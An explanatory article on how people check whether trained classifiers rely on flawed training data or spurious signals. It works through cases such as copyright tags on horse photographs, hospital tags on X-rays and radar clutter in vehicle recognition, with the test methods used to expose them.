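# How People Can Check Whether a Classifier Relies on Low-Quality Training Data

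## What it means for a classifier to rely on bad data

A classifier is a trained computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input may be a photograph, a page of text, a chest X-ray or a radar image, and there may be as few as two classes, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia. The model learns its rule for sorting inputs from examples, rather than following one that a person wrote. Poor examples can produce a poor rule, even one that gives the right answer nearly every time. The people responsible for the model therefore can't tell from a right answer alone whether the model reached it for a good reason.

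### How a classifier learns

Developers start with training data, a collection of inputs each labeled with its correct class. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program repeatedly runs examples through the function, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set, usually a random portion of the same collection that they held back from training.

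Any feature of the input that helps to predict the label will reduce the training error, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as evidence of pneumonia. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons were in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it fell to random guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned only where they were. At least three rules fitted the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which one the network had learned.

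Simplicity bias may explain why a classifier learns position instead of shape. When several cues predict the label, training tends to settle on the ones that are easiest to fit, such as background textures, colour casts or watermarks (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) provides some theoretical support. It analyses a small network whose real task is "exclusive or", in which the class depends on whether two features differ and neither feature is useful alone. The data also contain an irrelevant feature that predicts the class by itself. During training, this easy feature competes with the real pattern and eventually suppresses it. The result covers one simplified mathematical setting, but it matches what people keep finding in large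 models.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a classifier can learn the same shortcuts from a larger dataset if it has the same regularities.

### Kinds of low-quality training data

The most obvious defect is a wrong label. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which researchers use to train models that sort documents into 16 types. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and among the pages labelled "letter" the figure was 31%. Models learn these errors. For example, on the 1,166 test pages whose labels the audit corrected, LayoutLMv3, a leading model, gave the old, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the right one 15.7% of the time. Tests using the original labels had counted those repeated mistakes as correct. Software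 for finding label errors is of limited help here because it checks each label against the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. When pages are consistently mislabelled in the same way, that model learns the mistake too, so the software can miss it.

Correctly labeled data can also be a poor sample for the task. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, describes a study in which researchers trained models on adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children. The models wrongly flagged the youngest children most often, with an error rate as high as 50% at ages 0 to 1, according to Microsoft Research. AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets* reports that the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for known differences in image contrast between child and adult X-rays.

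Outdated examples are a special case of the same problem, because the sample was once representative. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models to tell male from female portraits in American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, each time using only portraits up to a cutoff year. Two convolutional networks, a common type of image model, averaged about 92.8% accuracy on unseen portraits from the last period they had trained on and about 79% on later ones. A simpler network lost only 7 percentage points, but its accuracy was much lower to begin with. Choosing the model with the best test score therefore did not protect against this decline. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the decline to cues that go out of date as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change, but they did not isolate the cues responsible.

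Degraded recordings reduce accuracy more evenly, at least until the damage is severe. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, took short stretches of DNA from three viruses, changed each letter with a set probability, retrained four types of classifier on the damaged sequences and tested them on intact ones. Accuracy fell in a straight line until the probability reached about 0.75, then collapsed. (If the replacement letters are evenly spread, at 0.75 the original letter is no more likely than any of the other three, so the sequences are pure noise.) Past that point all four classifiers assigned almost every sequence to the same virus. They agreed because they made the same errors, so agreement between models is not enough to show that they are accurate.

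The remaining kind, which comes up most often below, is the spurious signal, or shortcut. It is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For example, about 92% of the tobacco pages bear an identification code from the litigation. The codes follow the order of the archive, which correlates with document type, and nearly all the codes on handwritten pages begin with the digit 5. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of the codes alone, and it sorted documents into the 16 types with 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing.

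These defects make one another worse. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image models lost 12 to 18 points of accuracy on pages that fitted no category, fitted several, or left the reviewers unsure. The models lost only 2 to 4 points on the other pages. They had been using the codes mostly to reproduce labels that the content of the page did not support.

### Reliance

A classifier trained on flawed data may not rely on the flaw. Two publicly available classifiers, Donut and DocXClassifier, were trained on the tobacco pages with the codes in place. When the codes were erased, Donut's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, while DocXClassifier's fell by 0.9 points. Both classifiers could have learned to use this spurious signal, but only Donut relied on it heavily.

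A model relies on a feature if changing that feature would change its output, and it relies on certain training examples if its output would have changed had those examples been different or absent. The direct way to check for reliance is a counterfactual test, in which someone adds, removes or alters one feature and observes whether the output changes.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a number, the spurious score. Take a signal *s*, say a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, and the class *c* that it accompanies in the training data. Collect inputs that lack the tag and that the model does not assign to *c*. Add the tag to each one and run the model again. Then

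spurious score = (inputs that move to class *c*) ÷ (inputs collected).

In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85 on any of the signals they tried, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 on all of them, for every class. Those cutoffs suit an experiment that needs clear cases, but a real model may well score in between. A model with a low score for tags may also still rely on some other signal that nobody thought to add. Judging whether a signal is spurious requires someone who knows the subject.

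Editing the input may destroy real evidence along with the spurious kind. Larson and Leach checked for this using models that had never trained on the tobacco pages. Most of these became slightly more accurate once the codes were removed, so removing them had not made the pages harder to classify in general. The exception was folder covers, many of which have few printed marks besides the code. The accuracy of one of these models dropped from 79.9% to 69.4% on covers that were now almost blank.

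### A hospital tag, worked through

A classifier can score well on a test set while relying entirely on a spurious signal. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, 500 of which show a disease. A tag appears on 95% of the diseased images (475) and 5% of the healthy ones (25). A model trained on these images uses only the tag, predicting "diseased" when it is present and "healthy" when it is absent. The model is right about 475 diseased patients and 475 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 95%, and it will be about 95% on any test set from the same hospital. Its spurious score is 1, because adding the tag to any untagged image changes the prediction to "diseased".

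At a hospital that uses no tags, the model calls everyone healthy and so misses every diseased patient. If half the patients there have the disease, its accuracy drops to 50%. But accuracy can also hide this failure, because the same model would score 90% at a hospital without tags where only one patient in ten has the disease.

A radiologist at the first hospital who reviews 20 of the model's outputs may not notice that it relies on the tag. The tag and the true diagnosis disagree in 5% of cases, so the chance that the 20 include no such case is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A single error would reveal little, since every classifier makes some. The radiologist would need to see at least two to suspect a pattern, and the chance of that is about 26%. Recognizing these errors also requires knowing the true diagnosis in each case, which is often what the model is meant to provide.

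Something close to this has happened with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled images from two American institutions. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from one and 1.2% of those from the other. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third. A separate network could almost always identify which institution an image came from.

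Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the pneumonia rates in the training data from the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the model performed similarly at the third hospital. When the rates differed tenfold, the model did better on new images from the first two hospitals but not on images from the third. This is about as direct as evidence gets that a model's reliance comes from its training data, although the researchers could not rule out other differences between the hospitals in the original comparison.

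### Three faults that go by the name of bad data

When a system that uses a classifier makes a mistake, people tend to blame "bad data", but that phrase covers faults that need different remedies. Karr and Ruane treat a classifier in use as having at least three components: the classifier itself, its training data, and the data users later apply it to. If the training data were bad, the error will recur on every input that fits the pattern, and someone must retrain the classifier or restrict its use.

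A sound model can also perform badly because its input is poor. Many document classifiers depend on separate software that turns a scanned page into text. Larson and Leach report that a model called LayoutLMv2 reached 88.7% accuracy with one such program, while its developers had reported 95.3% with another, using the same model and test images. The remedy in this case is more accurate text extraction rather than retraining on cleaner labels.

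A wrong record in a database need not involve a classifier. Suppose a hospital's files list a penicillin allergy under the wrong patient. Any doctor or program that looks up the entry will get false information. Someone has to compare the record with the patient to find the error, because testing a model would not reveal it. But if a developer later trains a model on those files, the wrong record also becomes a wrong label in the training data.

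### Who is in a position to find out

The developer builds the model and has the training data, the code and usually weeks or months to work. In the invented hospital example, a developer who thought to check could count how often each tag appears with each label, which would take an afternoon. The developer could then remove the tags and retrain the model, or decide not to release it.

An auditor examines the model or its data separately from any individual decision. The owner decides how much access the auditor gets, and the auditor can often do no more than report what they find. The time an audit takes varies widely, and seven student volunteers needed about two years to check the labels of the 400,000 tobacco pages. Adebayo and colleagues begin their paper by imagining an engineer in a similar position. She is given a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has to decide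 whether it is defective, without knowing that it depends on a hospital tag.

The operator accepts or rejects individual outputs while the system is in use. An operator typically sees one input and one output, has minutes or seconds to decide, and can overrule the model in that case but cannot change the model. Operators are also prone to overreliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. This is a person's behavior, unlike a model's reliance on a tag, which is a fact about its outputs. A good record encourages overreliance. Zech and colleagues warn that clinicians may overestimate a system's accuracy in their own hospital if it did better where it was built. A radiologist who had watched the tag-reading model get 19 out of every 20 cases right would have good reason to trust it, and would go on trusting it at the hospital without tags.

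Researchers have tried to help all of these people with explanations, meaning information shown to a person about why a model gave an output, usually computed after training. There are three main kinds. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output, and for images software draws the scores as a heatmap. A concept test measures how much a class score depends on a feature that a person has named and illustrated with examples, such as the hospital tag. Someone has to suspect a particular feature before running a concept test, whereas software can draw a heatmap for any image. Training-example ranking lists the training examples with the most influence on a prediction.

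## Heatmaps and the copyright tag in the horse photographs

The best-known spurious signal found with heatmaps is a copyright tag on photographs of horses. The photographs belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. It covers 20 classes of object, including horses, boats and airplanes. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on this collection. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that computes statistics about small patches of an image and passes them to a simple classifier. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs.

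The two models did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above those without one, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network. The Fisher vector model trailed by an average of 12 points over all 20 classes, so horses looked like one of its strengths.

In the network's heatmaps, the highest scores were on the horse and its rider, but in the Fisher vector model's heatmaps, they were on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. These pictures came from one online archive of horse photographs. The tags were plainly visible, but nobody had reported them in almost a decade, perhaps because people checking the pictures looked at the horses. The "Clever Hans" in the paper's title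 was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

### How relevance propagation produces a heatmap

The heatmaps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. A neural network computes a score for each class by passing numbers through layers of simple units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Relevance propagation works backward from the class score. It divides the score among the neurons of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the pixels. At each layer,

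relevance of input *i* = sum over neurons *j* of (contribution of *i* to *j* ÷ all contributions to *j*) × relevance of *j*.

Suppose a tiny network has three inputs, which stand for the tag, the horse and the grass, and two neurons, A and B. The score for "horse" is A plus half of B. The tag contributes 4 to neuron A and the horse contributes 1, so A is 5. The horse contributes 3 to neuron B and the grass contributes 1, so B is 4. The score is therefore 5 + 2 = 7, of which A receives a relevance of 5 and B a relevance of 2. Passing these back through one layer gives:

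| Input | Share of A's relevance | Share of B's relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 4/5 × 5 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Horse | 1/5 × 5 = 1 | 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Grass | 0 | 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The relevances always add up to the class score, so the tag accounts for 4 of the 7 points here. Negative relevance marks evidence against the class. For example, the Fisher vector model recognized boats mostly by the water beneath them, and a person blocking the view of the water received strongly negative relevance.

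Erasing the tag in this example would lower the score by 4, because A would fall to 1 and B would stay the same. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as neurons that output zero whenever their total is negative, so a region's relevance may not equal the drop in score from removing it. Several versions of the rule exist, and they produce different heatmaps because they treat negative contributions differently. A heatmap is therefore a good way to choose a feature to test, but people still need to test whether the classifier relies on that feature.

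### Removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the models relied on the copyright tag by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified the picture as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

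These edits prove that the tag could decide the outcome, but they cover only a few pictures, and the paper gives no rate comparable to the spurious score. A comparison across the test set gives a better idea of the scale. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one, while the tag made little difference to the network. (The tagged pictures came from one archive, so they may also have been alike in other ways.)

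The other four fifths of the horse pictures didn't have the tag. Many of them came from riding competitions, and for those the model relied on the hurdles. It used similar cues for other classes, such as open sky for airplanes. When the researchers gave it a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it predicted "airplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the models learned to rely on the tag. The Fisher vector model computes separate statistics for different areas of the picture, so it can easily give a large weight to whatever appears along the bottom edge. The network had already learned what animals look like from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses, so a shortcut would have helped it less. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the two models were also trained on different editions of the PASCAL collection.

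### Searching a whole collection

A person who looks at heatmaps one by one may never open a picture that contains the spurious signal. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps into groups so a person only has to examine a few from each group.

The software first computes a heatmap for every picture in a class. It shrinks each heatmap to a 20-by-20 grid by adding up the relevance within each cell, then links it to the few heatmaps that resemble it most. If the model recognizes horses in several distinct ways, the heatmaps should form several clusters with few links between them.

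To count the clusters, the software builds a matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* records which heatmaps are linked and *D* records how many links each heatmap has. It then computes the eigenvalues of *L*, which are numbers that summarize the matrix's structure. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate clusters. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump to larger values.

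The Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses formed four clusters. In one, the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles. In the other two, it centered on the copyright tag, with one cluster for portrait-format pictures and the other for landscape-format ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal these groups, because the tag covers few pixels.

Clustering the heatmaps also revealed a problem with airplanes that the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. In one group of airplane pictures, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled out each picture by repeating the pixels at its border. For an airplane in flight, this usually produced a smooth blue band, which the network had learned to associate with airplanes.

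The researchers tested whether the network relied on the borders by filling them in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "airplane" score on airplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most and plain sky blue lowered it least, which is what we would expect if the network used a smooth, sky-colored edge as evidence of an airplane. The network still relied mainly on the airplanes themselves, so this was a weaker fault than relying on the copyright tag in the horse photographs.

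Software can group the heatmaps, but a person has to work out what the pictures in a cluster have in common and whether the model should use it. That judgment is easy for a copyright tag and harder for a hurdle, because a picture with a hurdle really is more likely to contain a horse. Someone then has to design a test like the one with the borders.

### Signals with no fixed place or shape

The method compares heatmaps on a fixed grid, so it groups pictures largely by where the relevance lies. The tag presumably produced two clusters because it occupies different cells in upright and wide pictures. A signal that could appear anywhere, or a color cast over the whole image, might not produce a recognizable cluster.

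One remedy is to compare relevance scores at a deeper layer of the network, where some neurons respond to a feature such as a texture wherever it appears in a picture. But a person can't view those scores as a meaningful heatmap, so they have to guess what the pictures in a cluster share.

In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested spectral relevance analysis on harder signals, using deeper layers where these worked better. They trained image classifiers on five tasks, four of them with two versions of the training data, for a total of nine cases. The follicle task used a small medical collection unchanged. Every other case had 1,000 pictures, 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing between versions of a model). In one of the two versions, the signal was present in 98% of one class and 2% of the other, so each rare combination, such as a smiling person without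 the usual watermark, had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The table gives the results for this version and for the follicles. "Balanced accuracy" is the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and signal, measured on new pictures.

| Task | Spurious signal | Validation accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Result of clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | Nearly all pictures sorted correctly |
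| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | Rare combinations mostly wrong |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | No usable clusters |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | Color cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | No usable clusters for healthy tissue |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 63% to 97% correct, depending on the group |

The clustering identified 30 pictures as having a bold watermark and showing people who weren't smiling, but only 20% of them had a bold watermark. This is surprising because the method was famous for finding signals like watermarks, although here every picture had a watermark and only its boldness varied.

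Sometimes the images clustered by a feature other than the color cast. A few tissue images contained a black bar, and all of these showed healthy tissue, so the analysis grouped them by the bar. Delzer and Bender count this as a distraction, but the bar may equally have been a real shortcut that nobody had planted. They had no labels to check this.

The work also took much more human effort than the original paper suggests. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the method lets researchers understand a classifier's strategy in seconds. Delzer and Bender found that automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they drew the group boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps, after trying many settings. They knew which signal they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

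### Wolves, huskies and snow

The people in these studies were specialists. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wanted to find out whether others would notice a flaw, so in *Why Should I Trust You?* they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 training pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

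Twenty-seven graduate students, each of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME and answered again. LIME is a program that hides patches of a picture in many combinations, records how the prediction changes, and displays the patches that matter most. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

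| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions were favorable. Snow is easy to see, the students already knew about spurious signals, and nearly half had suspected the snow without help. Both of the classifier's errors were also consistent with reliance on snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time to think. The students also never saw explanations for a sound classifier, so their trust may have fallen partly because they were shown explanations at all, rather than because they could tell a bad model from a good one. Adebayo and colleagues later found that heatmaps were much less useful when people did not know which flaw to look for.

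### Correcting a model through its explanations

Once someone has found a spurious signal, they can use the explanations to correct the model. In explanatory interactive learning, a person reviews predictions with their heatmaps and marks any region that the model should not have used. Developers then retrain the model, for example with a penalty for relevance in the marked regions. This method would suit the copyright tag well, because a reviewer can draw a box around it.

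Ribeiro and colleagues tried a simple form of this with text. They trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of online discussions. It was 94.0% accurate on test messages from the collection but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on details such as authors' names. Online workers with no training in machine learning looked at the words behind its predictions and deleted those that seemed irrelevant. Accuracy on the web pages improved over three rounds of deletion and retraining, with new workers in each round. A worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so each final classifier took about 11 minutes of work.

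Deleting a word is easier than removing a feature such as gender from a face. The method that worked best for Delzer and Bender uses altered pictures instead of heatmaps. Software changes each picture just enough to reverse the model's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the picture now belongs to the other class. If only the watermark has changed and the person still isn't smiling, the altered picture goes into the training set with its old label. This method gave the highest balanced accuracy in six of the nine cases. It raised balanced accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% for the squares and from 51.3% to 79.6% for the smiles, but made no difference in one of the two tissue cases.

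The teacher in these experiments was another model, which Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the spurious signal. A developer who had such data could simply train the classifier on it, so in practice a human expert would have to judge the pictures. With four altered versions of each picture, 1,000 pictures would require 4,000 judgments, or more than five hours of work at five seconds each.

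Other correction methods need to know which pictures contain the signal, so they work less well when the clustering is wrong. One of them, which penalizes sensitivity to the signal during training, reached a balanced accuracy on the smiling task of 68.7% with the true labels and 57.0% with labels from the clustering. Part of the problem was that the researchers had to choose the best version of each model using only two validation pictures of each rare kind, and the clustering had labeled some of those pictures wrongly.

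People may also give poor feedback. Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who saw a model succeed early came to rely on it too much, so their corrections could depend on the order of the examples. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, using two experiments with 713 participants in total. Each participant saw blurred photographs of people, with a box showing where a model had supposedly found the face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could control its errors exactly.

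In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 pictures, and the model's box was correct in 60% of them. The model improved from 40% correct in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, declined from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The order barely affected the quality of the feedback. In each group, participants' final boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the true face area. Picture difficulty mattered much more, with coverage of 88% on easy pictures and 62% on difficult ones.

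The one effect Pesenti and colleagues found was that early errors made people slightly less inclined to accept a wrong box on a difficult picture. In those cases, participants' final boxes overlapped the model's by 19% in the group that had seen many early errors and by 24% in the other two groups. Even perfect corrections would have left an average overlap of about 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes already covered a quarter of the face. The groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically, so the participants don't seem to have noticed the difference.

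In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 pictures and believed the developers had updated the model in between. The model was correct 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% of the time for everyone in the second. In the second session, the groups agreed with the model at almost the same rate, 61% to 63%, which suggests that people judge a model afresh if they believe it has changed.

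These results are encouraging for tasks where the reviewer knows what the right evidence looks like. Every participant knew what a face was and that each picture contained one. A reviewer checking heatmaps of tissue samples may not know whether a highlighted patch is a sign of cancer or an artifact of the hospital's equipment, and would have little time to decide in six seconds.

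## Radar recognition of vehicles by their background

Synthetic aperture radar images the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite by sending out radio pulses and combining the echoes. It works at night and in any weather, so armed forces use it to find and identify vehicles. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the pulses could not reach. The speckled gray around the vehicle is the echo from the ground, which radar engineers call clutter. Heatmaps exposed the copyright tag on the horse photographs because anyone can recognize a tag. But an untrained person can't tell one type of vehicle from another in a radar image, so a heatmap that highlighted a patch of speckle would mean little to them.

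More than half of the studies on classifying these images still use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*. US defense agencies made this collection of images in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle: four armored personnel carriers, two tanks, a rocket launcher, an air-defense vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, developers train a model on images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15°. Deep networks now score about 99%.

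### How the ground came to identify the vehicle

The vehicles stood on flat grassland, and most of the public images come from one location, but the background could still be a clue to the type of vehicle. Grass varies in height, density and moisture, all of which affect the echo, and the ground around each type of vehicle looks much the same in the training images as in the test images. This may be because each vehicle stayed in one spot while the aircraft flew around it, but the details that could confirm this are not public.

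*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the brightness of ten types of vehicle with that of the ground around them. (SAR ATR is automatic target recognition with synthetic aperture radar.) The BTR-70, a personnel carrier, was about 2.9 times as bright as the ground in the training images and 3.0 times as bright in the test images. For the ZSU-234, an air-defense vehicle, the ratios were 6.9 and 7.4. Ranked by this ratio, the ten types came in the same order in both sets, so a model that learned to use this contrast would do well on the test.

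The contrast also depends on how strongly the vehicle reflects, not only on the ground. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed the vehicles by blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, then trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel frame of ground. The network named the right vehicle in 73.3% of test images, compared with 10% for guessing. This result is unlikely to be explained by radar pulses bouncing between the vehicle and the ground beside it, which may leave some real evidence about the vehicle in the nearby ground. Blacking out a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels left much more of that ground visible but gave almost the same accuracy (74.9%).

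When Shaya did the reverse and showed a network only the 64-pixel square around the vehicle, it scored 98.5%, compared with 99.1% for a network trained on whole images. The vehicle is enough for a high score, but a model can reach most of that accuracy without it. Shaya notes that Schumacher and colleagues warned about the shared ground in 2004 and 2005.

### Hiding one region at a time

Training a network on the ground alone shows that the ground contains useful information, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020) tested for this reliance with a counterfactual test. They trained a network on whole MSTAR images, then blacked out the vehicle, its shadow or the ground in the test images, in every combination. The table shows how often the network was still right.

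| Visible part of the image | All ten types | BTR-70 | ZSU-234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Vehicle and ground | 65% | 98% | 72% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 5% | 99% |
| Ground and shadow | 27% | 29% | 4% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 6% | 99% |
| Ground only | 23% | 70% | 4% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 2% | 4% |

The network recognized the ZSU-234 by the vehicle itself. It recognized the BTR-70 more often from the ground alone than from the vehicle alone, although its accuracy on whole images was about the same for both vehicles. An auditor could run this test on a finished model without retraining it, if someone had outlined the vehicles and shadows.

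Results for a single vehicle type need some care. The network identified the truck 97% of the time from the ground alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may default to "truck" when uncertain. Blacked-out regions are also unlike anything in the training images, and they look rather like shadows.

These results are also hard to turn into a measure of how much each region matters, because hiding one region at a time counts some of the same accuracy twice. Hiding the ground lowered the network's accuracy by 65 percentage points, and hiding the vehicle lowered it by 71. These losses add up to more than the original 98 points because the network often needed both regions to get the answer right.

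### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Li and colleagues dealt with this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are regions of the image, and the winnings are the model's score for the correct class. Imagine starting with every region hidden and uncovering them one by one. Each region gets credit for the change in score when it appears. That change depends on what is already visible, so the method averages over every possible order:

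Shapley value of a region = average over all orders of (score just after uncovering it − score just before).

Suppose an image has only two regions, the vehicle and the background. The model's score for the correct class is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.6 with only the vehicle, 0.5 with only the background and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Credit to the vehicle | Credit to the background |
|---|---|---|
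| Vehicle first | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Background first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two averages add up to 0.8, which equals the rise in score from 0.1 to 0.9. The background's share is 0.35 ÷ 0.8, or about 44%.

Li and colleagues used three regions (vehicle, shadow and ground), which can appear in six orders. They filled hidden regions with faint random noise instead of black so that they would not look like shadows. They tested eight networks, three designed for radar (A-ConvNet, AM-CNN and MVGGNet) and five for photographs. Size in the table is the count of adjustable numbers in each network, and the last column comes from a second experiment.

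| Network | Size (millions) | Test accuracy | Vehicle's share | Ground's share | Ground's share with contrast evened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 95.7% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 97.2% | 53% | 27% | 11% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 92.8% | 41% | 31% | 24% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 93.1% | 38% | 33% | 24% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 95.8% | 33% | 34% | 23% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 95.8% | 35% | 39% | 37% |
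| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 98.0% | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 98.2% | 27% | 50% | 45% |

Every network relied considerably on the ground. ConvNeXt-Tiny relied on it most and was also the most accurate, so a developer choosing a model by its test score would have picked it. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle's contribution was negative for the four personnel carriers, meaning that uncovering the vehicle tended to lower the score for the right answer.

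In the second experiment, Li and colleagues adjusted the brightness of the ground so that every vehicle, whatever its type, was about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as its surroundings. The ground's share fell sharply in the two smallest networks, which had apparently been using the contrast, but hardly changed in the three largest. The adjustment left the ground's texture intact, and they conclude that larger networks can memorize texture. A developer who fixed only the obvious difference in contrast would therefore have corrected only some of the models.

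### Making a model ignore the ground

Several groups have tried to train models that ignore the background. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network that learns to give less weight to background features. This raised the accuracy of four models on the standard MSTAR test by 0.9 to 5.8 points. But the ground in the test images matches the ground in the training images, so a model that stopped using it would lose a helpful clue. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the method made the models rely less on the background.

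A better test is to replace the ground in the test images with random noise. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) describes a network that learns from vehicle outlines to separate information about the vehicle from information about the ground, and then classifies using only the vehicle information. On the MSTAR test images, this replacement lowered the network's accuracy from 93.9% to 92.0%. EfficientNet fell from 97.7% to 42.9%, ResNet from 95.5% to 15.2%, and MVGGNet from 99.3% to 8.2%, which is no better than guessing. The standard test, which uses the original images, would have ranked the new network last of the four.

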